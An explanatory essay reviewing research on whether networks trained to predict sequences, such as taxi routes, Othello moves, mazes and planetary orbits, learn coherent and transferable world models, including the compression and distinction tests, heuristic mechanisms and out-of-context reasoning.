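Testing single moves does not show whether a model's internal picture is coherent, because different positions usually allow the same next move. Two street corners, for example, may differ only in a dead end three blocks away. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, states that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is allowed from one but not the other, though that sequence may be long.

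### Compression and distinction

The researchers turn the theorem into two measurements. To measure *compression*, they choose a state and two histories that lead to it. They have the network generate 30 continuations after the first history and check whether it also accepts them after the second. A real network gives every token some probability, so they count a continuation as accepted if the network gives each of its tokens a probability above 0.01. The pair passes only if the network accepts all 30.

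The *distinction* test compares two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of continuations legal from only the first state that the network accepts after only the first history. Precision is the share of continuations accepted after only the first history that are really legal from only the first state.

Both measurements are necessary. The Connect-4 model treats all histories alike, so it has perfect compression, but its distinction recall is zero.

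### A map of Manhattan

The main experiment used directions for taxi rides on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each line of text gave an origin, a destination and a list of moves. The origins and destinations came from real rides, but the researchers generated the routes as shortest paths, as shortest paths after randomly changing the length of each street to imitate traffic, or as random walks. They trained transformers on each kind of route.

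| Training routes | Legal next move | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three networks did very well on the usual tests. The one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new pairs of origin and destination. But it passed the compression test for only a tenth of the states, and the network trained on random walks passed for half. When the researchers compared only single next moves, the random-walk network's compression was perfect, so its contradictions appeared only further along the route.

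A pair of histories fails if the network rejects even one of 30 continuations, so a rejection rate of 2.3 percent would bring the score down to 0.50 if rejections were independent. However, the researchers report that the number of continuations they sample makes little difference. This suggests that the network rejects many continuations for the pairs that fail, and that the low scores don't come from rare errors.

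The last column shows how the networks performed when forced to take detours. At each move, the researchers had a 10 percent chance of replacing the network's choice with a random legal move, and the network then had to find another way to the destination. These detours reduced the share of the shortest-path network's routes that were valid from 99 percent to 8 percent. Even a 1 percent chance of a detour at each move reduced it to 69 percent. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, and at that rate about a third of routes that long would include at least one detour, so a single detour was probably enough to ruin most routes that had one. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74 percent of the time when the chance of a detour at each move was 75 percent.

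The researchers also tried to reconstruct the map implied by each network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added an imaginary one only when a route required it. For the random-walk network, the map included streets running in impossible directions and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets. To check whether random errors could explain this, the researchers added them to correct routes at the same rate as the network's. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

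### Would an ideal predictor pass?

Some of these scores would be low even for a network with a perfect map. An ideal predictor of shortest paths gives almost no probability to a legal but roundabout route, and the distinction test counts this as a failure to recognise a legal route. Balogh and Jelasity similarly argue that training on good chess games does not train a network to separate illegal moves from bad ones.

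An ideal predictor could also fail the compression test. In the noisy data, the altered street lengths stay fixed for a whole trip. If the driver has already avoided one avenue, that avenue was probably slow on this trip, so the best prediction depends on how the driver reached the current corner. The belief state then contains more than the car's position and destination. The same is true of games between humans, where earlier moves give information about the players' skill.

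These objections hardly apply to the network trained on random walks, so it is the fairest test of the three. It distinguished different states almost perfectly but treated equivalent histories alike only half the time.

### The choice of training games

The same measurements gave very different results for two networks from the original Othello experiments. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. With a 10 percent chance of a random detour at each move, 97 percent of games remained legal for the network trained on random games, compared with 5 percent for the one trained on championship games.

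Next-token prediction can therefore produce a nearly coherent model if the training data cover the possible states well. Random games and random walks visit many situations that skilled players and efficient drivers avoid. But the random datasets were also larger. The random-walk network had about 39 times as many training tokens as the shortest-path network, and the Othello network trained on random games had many more games than the one trained on skilled players' games. Network size alone doesn't explain the taxi results, because the noisy-path and random-walk networks were the same size.

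Balogh and Jelasity object that the 0.01 threshold is arbitrary, and they use a stricter standard without a threshold. They call a network *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every legal history, so one illegal move disproves soundness. None of their 24 chess networks was sound. The most effective opponent chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against the network trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 10 million random games, this opponent provoked an illegal move 97 percent of the time.

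Their results complicate the case for random data. An opponent playing random legal moves succeeded 67 percent of the time against that network, but only 11 percent of the time against one trained on 16 million human games. This may be because a network trained on human games beats a random opponent quickly, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that human games always produce a worse model of the rules.

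### Seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that remain. Suppose the statements in one puzzle are that A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2, and those in another are that C is in seat 3 and A is two seats away from C. Both puzzles leave only the order A, B, C, so a coherent model should answer any further question about the seating the same way in both.

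GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the arrangement, yet its compression score was only 0.21. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights had the best compression score, 0.53. No model scored above 0.57 on distinction recall.

In this version of the test, the researchers asked a model about up to five further statements and counted a failure if it accepted any of them after one set of statements but not after the equivalent set. If each answer were independent, GPT-4's score would imply that it contradicted itself on about 27 percent of the statements. That is too often to dismiss as occasional errors, especially since the models could reason in writing first. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may score much higher. But the comparison shows that a model can get a perfect score on a task and still often contradict itself about the same simple situation.

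### One neuron's rule

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports on how the Othello network computes its board. The researchers, who included Adam Karvonen, looked at individual neurons, the small units inside each layer. One neuron in the second layer follows this rule:

If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

Here "yours" means belonging to whoever just played A4. The rule makes sense because A4 is at the left edge of the board. A disc there often traps the discs on B4 and C4 against another of that player's discs on D4, and then all four belong to that player.

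But if the move on A4 instead flipped discs along a diagonal and left the row unchanged, the neuron marks the wrong owner, and later layers have to correct it. The rule also applies only to that row, whereas a person who understands how discs flip would use the same principle everywhere on the board.

Other neurons help choose legal moves. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs along a line that make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. In three of the later layers, the researchers found neurons that detect particular arrangements almost perfectly and promote the matching move. Together, they covered 75 percent of the arrangements. When the researchers switched off such neurons in the middle and later layers, the probability of the matching move fell by 1.5 percentage points on average, while the probabilities for other squares barely changed. Some neurons responded mainly to how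 many moves had been played, which helps because edge squares are rarely legal early in the game.

The researchers call this an interim report. They say they can't rule out that the network also learned a single compact procedure, but their best guess is that it did not.

### Arithmetic by many small hints

Similar rules appear in language models trained on ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =". In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each middle and later layer were enough to compute most answers. The researchers matched 91 percent of these neurons to simple heuristics.

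One neuron, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond to the last digit, or to whether a number is even. To see how these effects could combine, suppose one neuron promotes numbers from 150 to 180, another promotes numbers ending in 8, and a third promotes numbers from 140 to 165. The only number all three promote is 158, the correct answer. Claude added 36 and 59 in much the same way.

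If the network depends on these heuristics, removing one should mainly affect the problems it applies to. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy on those problems from 95 percent to an average of 66 percent, and reduced it less on other problems. In another model, Pythia, removing the 25 most relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero throughout the part of training that the researchers examined, so the heuristics had apparently not replaced an earlier method.

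Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic with many heuristics, rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. About 500,000 sums of two whole numbers have a result of at most 1,000, but only about 3,200 neurons are important for addition, so the heuristics are far more compact than a table of answers. They are less reliable than the method children learn at school. When the model got a problem wrong, the heuristics had given the correct answer slightly too little support. A shortage of relevant heuristics wasn't the cause, since the problems it got wrong matched more of them on average than the problems it got right.

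The models in the study treat a number such as 226 as a single token, so they have no direct access to its digits, which makes column-by-column addition difficult. A model that reads each digit separately might learn something closer to that method. The researchers also acknowledge that they looked for rules people can recognise, and might have missed a pattern that connects those rules.

### Do many rules amount to a model?

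The definition of a coherent model doesn't restrict how a network computes the state. Othello-GPT appears to work by local rules, yet the version trained on random games was almost perfectly coherent. Local rules alone therefore don't show that a network lacks a world model, at least in the two weaker senses.

In the comments on the Othello report, one reader argues that a general algorithm can also look like a mass of local rules. Someone watching a computer run a short program for finding legal moves would see a long series of separate checks on particular squares. If the computer did all the checks at once, they wouldn't even have an order. The reader suggests asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. By this standard, the small network that learned addition modulo 113, where 112 + 1 = 0, has an algorithm, because one formula gives all its partial scores.

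Othello-GPT is harder to classify. The 1,036 arrangements follow from one rule about trapping discs, so the neurons that detect them might count as a general rule written out square by square. But a neuron that marks the wrong owner and has to be corrected by other neurons doesn't follow from that rule. To test whether the network learned a general rule or each case separately, researchers could remove every game containing a certain arrangement from the training data and retrain the network. It should still recognise that arrangement only if it learned a general rule.

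The design of a transformer also encourages such shortcuts. To follow an Othello game, a person updates the board after each of up to 60 moves. The network has eight layers and can't feed the finished board from one move into the calculation for the next, so it must work out many flips in parallel. A network that writes down the state after each step avoids this limit. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies compression and distinction to the neurons of such networks. If N₁ and N₂ are the sets of neurons active after two histories that lead to the same state, then

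compression = neurons in both sets / neurons in either set

The study concludes that networks that write out their steps recover the automaton. Networks may therefore use local rules partly because they have to answer without writing out steps.

Whether the rules are local matters most when conditions change. Melanie Mitchell expects Othello-GPT's rules to fail on a larger board, and small models trained to solve mazes had similar trouble. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the language model T5 on mazes of different sizes. The version trained on 5 × 5 mazes solved 81 percent of new 5 × 5 mazes but only 9 percent of 9 × 9 mazes. Larger mazes are harder, but a version trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 54 percent of them, so the first version had evidently learned a method that depended on maze size. A network that predicts planetary orbits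 could likewise be accurate without having learned a law that applies to other systems.

### The same maze in two formats

In their main experiment, Li, Zhu and colleagues gave four chatbots from 2025 the same mazes in text, both as a list of every pair of connected cells and as a grid of characters with a symbol for each wall. A chatbot that built the same internal map from either description should solve the mazes about equally often in both formats.

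| Model, reasoning step by step | 5 × 5, list | 5 × 5, grid | 7 × 7, list | 7 × 7, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% |

Three of the four models did much better with the list. GPT-5 mini scored about the same in both formats on the small mazes, mostly because it did badly with both. The list helps only a model that works through it. Without the instruction to reason step by step, Gemini solved 8 percent of the small mazes from the list and 34 percent from the grid.

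The researchers conclude that the models lack a robust spatial world model. Another explanation is that the models had trouble reading the grid. A language model receives a row of characters as a string of tokens, so it has to work out which cell lies above which before it can build a map. A model could struggle with that step and still be good at spatial reasoning. The scoring also counted only an exact match with the reference answer as correct, even though the mazes often had several valid routes. That lowers all the scores but doesn't obviously explain the difference between formats.

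In another test, the researchers asked four questions about distances in a maze, and the fourth repeated the first. Gemini and GPT-5 mini recalculated the answer to the repeated question, while Claude often referred to its earlier analysis. The researchers treat recalculation as a sign that a model does not accumulate spatial knowledge. This is weak evidence, since someone with an accurate map might also retrace a route when asked about it again. The researchers didn't examine the models' activations, and they note that the models may encode spatial structure without using it consistently.

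### Is the next-token objective to blame?

If predicting one token at a time causes the incoherence, a different objective should reduce it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second task to ordinary training. A small extra network receives the transformer's final activations at one position and the next token, and learns to predict the activations at the next position. Training also adjusts the transformer to make its activations easier to predict.

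If both tasks succeed perfectly, the activations provably contain a belief state. The current activations give the probabilities for the next token. Together with that token, they also give the next activations, which give the probabilities for the token after that, and so on for the whole future. The activations must therefore contain everything in the past that helps to predict the future. In practice, neither task succeeds perfectly, so the effect needs testing.

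The researchers trained several networks on the random taxi routes, making six passes through the data, whereas Vafa and colleagues made one. Detour robustness in the table is the share of routes that were valid when each move had a 75 percent chance of a detour.

| Training objective | Compression | Detour robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several tokens ahead | 0.64 | 95% |
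| Next token and next activations | 0.71 | 95% |

Ordinary next-token prediction scored 0.65 on compression here, compared with 0.50 in the earlier study. Longer training probably accounts for much of this gain, although the networks may have differed in other ways. Adding the new task raised compression by another 0.06 and clearly made the network better at handling detours. Predicting several tokens ahead also improved how the network handled detours, but it left compression almost unchanged. Another method of predicting several tokens reduced compression to 0.32.

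Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, explain why training a network to predict further ahead can also cause mistakes. Suppose the training routes are A → C → E and B → D → E. A network that must predict two steps ahead learns that both A and B lead to E. In a simple model, training strengthened the connection from A to D because D also leads to E, even though no route went from A to D. Predicting further ahead therefore makes histories with a shared future more alike inside the network, but it can also strengthen a move from one history that is legal only from the other.

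To counter this, they also trained the network to match the activations that occur along the real route. On the shortest-path taxi data, compression rose from 0.108 with ordinary training to 0.143 with their best method, but distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285. Even after 30 passes through the data, the ordinary network's compression was hardly better than the 0.10 that Vafa and colleagues reported for this kind of data, so more training doesn't seem to help much when all the routes are shortest paths.

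Both methods still include next-token prediction, so these experiments can't show what would happen without it. Accurate predictions of the next internal state may not be enough for planning. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (Wang, Cai and Hong, 2026) proves that errors can grow over many steps even when each single-step prediction is as good as possible. So far, changing the objective has raised compression on the taxi routes by at most 0.06, while compression differed by 0.40 between the networks trained on random walks and those trained on shortest paths. The variety and amount of training data seem to matter more for coherence than whether a network predicts one token or several.

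## Whether predicting a system teaches the laws behind it

In the early seventeenth century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus (one of the two points that define an ellipse). His laws predicted the planets' positions very accurately but did not explain why orbits have this shape. Isaac Newton later derived Kepler's ellipses from a law of gravity:

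F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also predicts what would happen in situations nobody has observed, such as Jacob Andreas's example of a Sun five percent heavier. If the Sun suddenly gained that much mass, the Earth's year would shorten to about 332 days. An ellipse fitted to the Earth's past positions can't predict this change.

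A network that predicts orbits might have learned something like Kepler's ellipses or something like Newton's law. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tried to find out which by testing whether such a network has a transferable model.

### Guesses from a few examples

The researchers fine-tune copies of a trained network on 100 invented tasks that depend only on the true state, using about 100 examples per task, and compare the copies' guesses for other inputs. They call this test an *inductive bias probe*, although it doesn't read activations as an ordinary probe does.

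When the answers are 0 or 1, two scores are enough. For inputs x and x′,

agreement = P(same guess for x and x′, if they share a state)

separation = P(different guesses for x and x′, if their states differ)

The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For continuous quantities such as speed, they compare the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the oracle makes similar predictions for two inputs, the network should too.

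### Orbits without forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and recorded the position of every body either weekly or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun), and treated each bin as a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stayed still.

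In Newton's mechanics, an orbit's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers created 100 tasks in which the answer was a weighted sum of these quantities. After fine-tuning, the network often produced similar outputs for orbits in very different states. It also often produced different outputs for orbits whose states were very similar.

The training data revealed little about one part of the state, the planets' masses. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so a planet's mass had almost no effect on any position, and even an ideal predictor could have ignored it. But the researchers got nearly the same result when they trained a network on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range. Those positions do contain information about the masses, because the heavier body in a pair stays closer to the common centre.

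The researchers also fine-tuned the original network to predict forces. They gave it 1 percent of the true force vectors along the orbits of the planets in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test, they trained it to predict the strength of the force using about 9,000 simulated systems, plus two known values from each test system. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions.

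| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them leave out distance. The same search recovered the correct law all five times when it was given an oracle's guesses, so the search method didn't cause the failure. The oracle contained no physics and based each guess on the two known cases whose true states were most similar to the new one.

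It is safer to conclude that the network's guesses did not follow any simple law than to conclude, as Vafa and colleagues do, that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and the search could easily return five different formulas if no short one fits.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that very accurate prediction guarantees a transferable model. It is less surprising given what the training rewarded. The researchers generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. A network could predict every position by working out the ellipse and continuing along it, without representing a force, so the loss did not favor Newton's description over Kepler's.

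### Boards with the same legal moves

The same paper tested whether networks trained on 20 million Othello games use the board when they learn something new. The researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1. All the games in this test were reorderings of the same ten moves, so a network couldn't tell the boards apart by which squares the players had used.

They also fine-tuned the networks on three more natural questions about the board: which colour had more discs, whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black had more discs along the edges. The table compares a transformer trained to predict Othello moves with one that started from random weights.

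| Transformer | Agreement | Separation | Majority colour | Top or bottom half | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% | 85.5% | 96.7% |
| Trained on Othello moves | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.6% |

With random labels, learning the game did not make the transformer more likely to treat identical boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at separating different ones. But learning the game greatly improved its accuracy on the natural questions. A random label for one board gives no information about any other board, while the number of discs of each colour follows directly from a good representation of the squares. The natural questions may therefore be a fairer test of whether the transformer can reuse what it learned, and the results suggest that it can.

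Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better scores on their test also do better on the natural questions. They combine the two scores by dividing agreement by one minus separation, and report correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, leaving out the signs. When recalculated from the paper's scores, all three correlations are negative, so networks with higher combined scores tended to be less accurate. One network with very scattered guesses accounts for much of the largest correlation, but the figures still don't support the claim that the test predicts how well a network will transfer.

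The paper also suggests that if the networks don't use the full board, they group boards by which moves are legal next. For the transformer, separation was 0.46 between different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 between boards with different legal moves. The four other kinds of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned one of these to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

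Next-token prediction would encourage this kind of shortcut. But two boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike in other ways. A learner that represents the board accurately might therefore give similar boards similar answers and lose points for separation too.

### Language models that know Newton's law

Language models have an advantage over the orbit network because their training text includes many explanations of Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of those moments. The models had to fill in the missing force values. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun, but not that the values to fill in were forces.

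The example prompt in the paper shows how Newton's law would have helped. At position (−26.06, −7.01), the value is 2.9077 × 10⁻⁵ and the squared distance from the sun is 728.3. Multiplying the two gives 0.0212, and the next known value gives the same product. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the law predicts 0.0212 / 656.5, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' predictions were poor, even though there was no limit on how much reasoning they could write out. Some of the errors may have come from producing 450 numbers in a row. Five solar systems are also a small sample.

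Other researchers have found a similar gap between how well models predict and how well they use what they have learned. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could pick up a structure from the prompt and use it in a new task. Most of the leading models it tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted the next token reasonably well. They often did much better than open models on the new task, particularly when the structure was a simple line, but they did not fully solve it.

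Even if a language model had recovered the force law, it might only have been recalling a textbook. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much recall can matter. A model with 20 billion weights had to say which of two scientific explanations reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein's relativity reinterpreted earlier ideas about the aether. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The model was right 87 percent of the time when the descriptions used the real names, but only 48 percent of the time when the researchers replaced them. However, it got the relativity example right every time, even with the names replaced.

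Training a model only on text older than a discovery would avoid this problem. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a model published on Hugging Face, was first trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Its developer then used rewards to train it to reason about observations that contradict the physics of that time, such as the photoelectric effect, so we can't tell from its answers what a model would learn from prediction alone.

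### How the network receives positions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues designed it. Before training, the network has no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Each bin starts as a random list of 768 numbers, and training has to adjust 7,000 of these lists until they reflect the bins' positions. A linear probe on the trained lists recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. When plotted with the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds of points.

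To study how such a map forms, they trained small networks to predict points on a wave, and varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The error of the map followed a simple formula:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Using ten times as many bins multiplies the error by 10^1.33, or about 21. Offsetting that increase would take about 14 times as much data.

The formula doesn't extend to the orbit network, though. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it gives an error of about one ten-millionth, but the measured error was 0.14. In larger experiments, Liu and colleagues found that adding data helped less and less, while reducing the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map. They also acknowledge that a network might store positions in a way that a linear probe can't read. The orbit network's predictions were so accurate that it must have used finer information about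 position than the probe found.

A more direct solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and train it to reduce the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors built up when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat bins at every data size they tested.

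### Ellipses or forces

Even this improved network did not represent forces precisely. In Newton's mechanics, however, the next position depends only on the two most recent ones, if the steps are short:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + Δt² × acceleration

The acceleration points towards the sun, and its strength is GM / r², where M is the sun's mass. For example, suppose GM is 1, the time step Δt is 0.2, and a planet on a circular orbit has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Without gravity it would continue to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration is (−1, 0), which lowers the first coordinate by 0.04 and gives (0.980, 0.199), the next point on the circle.

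Liu and colleagues therefore limited how many earlier positions the network could use. They then trained linear probes on each layer's activations to read the strength of the force and its two components. They trained other probes to read the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector that gives its orientation. The table shows approximate R² values for the best layer.

| Positions the network can use | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
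|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With only two positions, the network represented the force. As the researchers increased the number to 100, the force became steadily harder to read from the network and the ellipse became easier, until the network represented the ellipse almost perfectly, as Kepler would have described it.

Reading the force from the network with two positions is a weaker result than it seems. Rearranging the formula gives

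acceleration ≈ (next − 2 × current + previous) / Δt²

so any network that predicts accurately from two positions must compute something close to the force. The sun also had the same mass in every simulation, so the network couldn't have learned how gravity depends on mass. And the researchers did not change the encoded force to see whether the predictions changed, or fine-tune the network on new tasks. They showed that the network contains a readable force, but not that it has a transferable model of gravity.

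Still, the experiment partly supports the view that prediction leads to a world model. Nobody trained the network on forces, and it came to represent them because they helped it predict. But the successful network no longer predicted tokens, and researchers limited its context to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. A language model can't work with so little context, since the meaning of a sentence often depends on something many pages earlier.

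The networks with longer contexts also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Lower loss was therefore associated with Kepler's description, and training a network to predict better would not by itself have led it to learn Newton's.

### Keeping the tokens

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and next-token prediction but added other training signals. In one version, the network also learned to output each planet's angular momentum, which depends on the planet's mass, distance and sideways speed and stays constant along an orbit. The network's average squared error when continuing orbits for 128 steps fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square astronomical units. All three training runs improved, but the results without the extra signal varied so much that the size of the gain is uncertain.

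This signal required the researchers to calculate a physical quantity they already knew to be important, but another version didn't require this. Its network learned to predict each planet's position relative to its star and how its own activations for a planet would change as the planet moved. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the networks on 25 force values per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine averaged 0.337 for the ordinary network and 0.544 for the new version. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further training, the averages fell to 0.271 and 0.413.

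A network can therefore get better at learning about forces even when space is split into tokens. But a cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees, so even the better network was far from learning that gravity points towards the star. The comparison also used only one pretraining run for each version.

### Facts that no document states

Large language models sometimes transfer what they learn much more successfully. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses "out-of-context reasoning" for cases in which a model reaches a conclusion that requires reasoning that does not appear in the text it is processing. In one form, the model infers a fact from many training examples, none of which states it.

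In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no example said so. Each known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, and a single distance fits a circle of places, so the model had to combine several examples to identify the city. When the researchers asked what these places were, without showing the model any distances, it named the right city 56 percent of the time. It could also answer questions about the country and its typical food.

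In another task, the model learned from individual input-output pairs of unnamed functions. One function might turn 19 into 6 by dividing by three and rounding down. The model could often write out the definition of a simple function, and could work backwards from an output to an input. It was much less reliable with more complicated functions. In a third task, it learned from individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90 percent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. The researchers could identify which coin a model had trained on from its answers in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4.

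GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them, and didn't let it write out its reasoning. It essentially failed on the cities and coins. So the model had probably inferred the facts during fine-tuning, rather than when it was asked the question.

Later research found similar effects for less concrete facts. Evans describes a model that learned to make risky financial choices from data that never mentioned risk, and then called itself "risk-loving". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses experiments in which models learned which sources in their training data were reliable and absorbed more from those sources.

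These results are better evidence of a transferable model than any of the orbit network's results. To name Paris from its distances to other cities, a language model needs usable information about where cities are and the ability to apply it to a task it has never seen. Pretraining on text evidently supplied much of both, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also had post-training.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied what fine-tuning changes inside a model. They repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion weights. They found that adding a single list of numbers to the activations wherever the made-up name appeared worked as well as ordinary fine-tuning, or better. Their explanation is that the model already represents concepts such as Paris or division by four, and training connects the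 new name to one of them. The model can then do anything with the new name that it can do with the concept.

On this account, the model picks out a concept it already has, which is easier than discovering a new one. The pretraining text had described many aspects of Paris, including its location, language and food. The orbit network had trained only on positions, so it had no existing concept of force for fine-tuning to connect to.
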